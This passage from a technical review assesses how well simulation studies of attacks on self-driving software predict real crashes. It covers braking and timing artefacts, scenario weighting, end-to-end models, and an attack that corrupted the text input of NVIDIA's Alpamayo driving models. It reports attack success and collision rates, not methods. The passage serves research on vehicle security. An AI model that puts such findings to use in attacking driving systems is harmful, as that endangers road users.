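If a simulated vehicle stops right at an obstacle and the real brakes are 10 percent weaker, the real vehicle hits the obstacle at 32 percent of its original speed, or 16 km/h from 50 km/h. But with a simulated deceleration of $a$ = 7.5 m/s², the weaker brakes lengthen the stopping distance from 50 km/h by only 1.4 metres, so a vehicle that stops with five metres to spare in simulation would very probably stop in reality too. Readers can judge which results depend on such details when studies report the remaining distance or the impact speed.

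Simulators with overly strong brakes understate collisions with real obstacles and exaggerate how suddenly a vehicle stops for a phantom one. In the Apollo replay, for example, the vehicle stopped from 43 km/h within a second.

Simulator timing also makes the results too optimistic. Sahu and colleagues ran CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator advances by 0.05 seconds and then pauses until the driving network responds. A real vehicle keeps moving while the network computes. If the network needs 0.2 seconds, a real vehicle braking from 50 km/h at 7.5 m/s² hits, at about 23 km/h, an obstacle that the simulated vehicle barely avoided.

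Synchronous mode therefore tends to understate crashes. It would also hide the effect of an attack that slows computation, unless researchers add the delay themselves, as Ma and colleagues did for SlowPerception. Without synchronous mode, a computer overloaded by running both the simulator and the driving stack may deliver sensor data late, causing crashes that would not have happened on the vehicle's own hardware.

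### Stack version and tuning

Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey of sensor attacks that an error has to get through the whole stack to cause harm. A simplified stack has fewer places where the error can be stopped. For example, the simulated vehicle in the stop-sign study lacked the lasting memory for signs that most of the commercial cars had. Researchers also usually design their attacks with full knowledge of an open-source detector. Most of the sign attacks failed against the commercial cars, whose software is secret.

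For attacks that hide objects, these simplifications probably overstate crashes more often than they understate them, but the way a vehicle's braking is tuned can reverse this. With the unmodified FTE attack at 35 mph, the simulated vehicle ran the stop sign only in runs with gentle braking. A company that limits braking for passenger comfort might therefore make its vehicles more vulnerable than ones that brake harder.

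For phantom objects, it is harder to predict whether simulation overstates or understates the effect on a real vehicle. A commercial stack may avoid some needless stops by waiting for a second sensor to confirm the object before braking, but it may also have extra safety checks that cause more of them by stopping the vehicle whenever its sensors disagree.

Software updates affect some findings more than others. Retraining a detector may defeat an adversarial patch designed for it. A rule that discards any object detected by only one sensor leaves the vehicle vulnerable to attacks on a single sensor until developers change it. Findings that depend on such a rule are therefore more likely to apply to other software versions than the success rate of a particular patch.

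### Scenarios and traffic behaviour

Researchers usually simulate situations in which an error would matter, such as an obstacle in the only lane. This is an efficient way to find dangerous failures, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Let $w_s$ be the share of attacked approaches that take place in situation $s$, and $c_s$ the crash rate in that situation. The overall crash rate is

$$C = \sum_s w_s\,c_s .$$

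If an attack always causes a crash in a situation that makes up 5 percent of approaches, and never causes one otherwise, the overall crash rate is 5 percent. A simulation of only that situation would give a crash rate of 100 percent.

This overstatement applies to an attack that many vehicles encounter under varying conditions, such as a patch left on a sign for weeks. An attacker who waits for one vehicle can choose the road, the weather and the time of day, so the simulated rate may be closer to the real rate for that kind of attack. The attacker has less control over traffic, such as a car following closely behind.

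Simulations without following traffic understate the danger of needless braking. If simulated road users never react, a simulation can also overstate danger, because a real pedestrian may step back when a vehicle fails to brake, and an oncoming driver may swerve or slow down. On balance, a deliberately chosen scenario tends to overstate the average crash rate.

### Whether the findings apply to end-to-end models

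Much of the evidence from modular stacks concerns how a tracker handles missed detections. End-to-end models do not need a separate list of objects or a rule that deletes a track after a fixed number of misses, so thresholds from Apollo or Autoware do not directly apply to them.

A brief error may affect an end-to-end model more than a system with a typical tracker, which would keep its existing tracks through a single bad frame. When Sahu and colleagues blurred one camera frame in eleven, about two per second, Transfuser had two collisions and its driving score fell from 100 to 36, even though they left its LiDAR input untouched. Under the same attack, Interfuser, which passes its network's output through a safety controller, ran a red light but finished the route without a collision, and its score fell from 74 to 70. This suggests that explicit safety rules can limit the effect of errors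 in an end-to-end model too, although the study has only one result for each setting.

The models tested by Fernandez and colleagues also differ from modular stacks, in which detecting a pedestrian in the vehicle's path would normally make the planner brake. At the pedestrian crossing, LeapVAD's descriptions under attack mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 percent of frames, yet it recommended the dangerous action in 68.4 percent. These shares add up to 116.6 percent, so it did both in at least 16.6 percent of frames. The overlap may be partly an artefact, because the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", and a sentence saying that there was no pedestrian could also count.

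*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) measured driving outcomes in two end-to-end models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, which generate a trajectory and a short explanation of the situation. The attack corrupted the models' text input by changing letters, capitalization and word order. It is not a perception attack, because it left the camera images unchanged, but the results show how errors develop in a closed loop.

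In simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the attack succeeded against Alpamayo1 in 72 percent of scenes and against Alpamayo1.5 in 48 percent, where success meant a large enough deviation in the model's driving. Yet successful attacks on Alpamayo1 added only about three or four collisions. As with modular stacks, an attack can succeed far more often than it causes crashes.

Attacks also succeeded more often in the closed loop. The open-loop success rates were 34 and 12 percent, even though the attacker could try up to 100 corruptions per scene, while the closed-loop tests used a single random corruption at each step. The two tests define success differently, but the increase is consistent with small deviations adding up as the vehicle moves. Findings from modular stacks are therefore a reason to test an end-to-end model in a closed loop, but they do not predict its crash rate.

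### Simulators built from real recordings

Teymoorianfard and colleagues used NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator with scenes from NuRec, NVIDIA's dataset of reconstructed drives. This should reduce two of the gaps between simulation and real driving. The scenes are based on real camera images, so they should look more realistic than hand-built graphics, and their road layouts and traffic come from actual drives.

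Researchers can directly test the rendering of a simulator built from a recorded drive by sending the virtual vehicle along the original path and running the detector on both the reconstructed and the recorded images. Any difference in detection rates would come from the reconstruction. This test isn't possible in a purely virtual city because there are no original images to compare.

The test is less informative once the vehicle leaves the recorded path, which a successful attack often makes it do. The software then has to generate views that no camera recorded, and errors in those views could themselves cause the driving model to make mistakes. Other road users who only repeat their recorded movements won't react when the attacked vehicle swerves towards them. The simulation also has to model any physical attack, since the original recording contains neither the adversarial patch nor the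 laser pulses.

*ReasonBreak* shows that an attack's effect can be hard to separate from other failures. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road when it wasn't under attack, and the attack sometimes made this less frequent. These results don't show whether the model or the reconstructed scene caused the failures.

To account for normal deviations, Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the deviation in the benign run from the deviation in the attacked run,

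$$\Delta_t = D^{\text{attack}}_t - D^{\text{benign}}_t ,$$

where $D_t$ is the vehicle's distance from its recorded position at time $t$. They counted an attack as successful if the average of $\Delta_t$ exceeded a threshold over any sufficiently long part of the run.

This corrects for a vehicle that always drifts in the same way, but not for random differences between runs, which could make two benign runs drift apart by more than the threshold. Applying the same rule to pairs of benign runs would show how often it produces a false success.

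Reconstructed scenes are most convincing when the vehicle stays close to the recorded path, for example when an attack makes it brake in its lane. They are less convincing when it swerves onto a part of the road that the original cameras barely recorded. Errors in the reconstructed images could make the model either miss a real obstacle or avoid an imaginary one, so it is uncertain whether they lead to overstating or understating crashes.

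### What is lost when a simulator is discontinued

A large share of the collision and violation rates in this literature come from SVL, a simulator that LG no longer develops. Researchers used it to simulate the cone collisions, the stop-sign violations, the ControlLoc crashes, and the Apollo and Autoware stalls. Community software may keep old installations running, but keeping them compatible with newer driving stacks will probably get harder.

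Moving an experiment from SVL to CARLA or AWSIM changes the graphics, vehicle physics and connections to the driving stack. If an attack that always caused a crash in SVL fails in CARLA, the cause could be any of these changes or a newer version of the stack. To separate the effect of the simulator from that of the newer stack, researchers would have to run the old stack in both simulators before updating it. Any evidence that SVL agreed with physical tests would not automatically apply to its replacement.

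Even a maintained simulator changes between releases. Sahu and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.10.1, and Fernandez and colleagues used 0.9.14. Publishing the exact software, settings, random seeds and logs makes it easier to repeat a result or investigate a discrepancy.

Error-injection studies are easier to repeat in a different simulator than studies that render the attack, because the measured errors do not depend on the simulator's graphics. Wang and colleagues published detection rates for each sign at each distance, so another team can inject the same rates. Researchers repeating a rendered attack need the original patch or object, and its effect on the detector may change with the new graphics.
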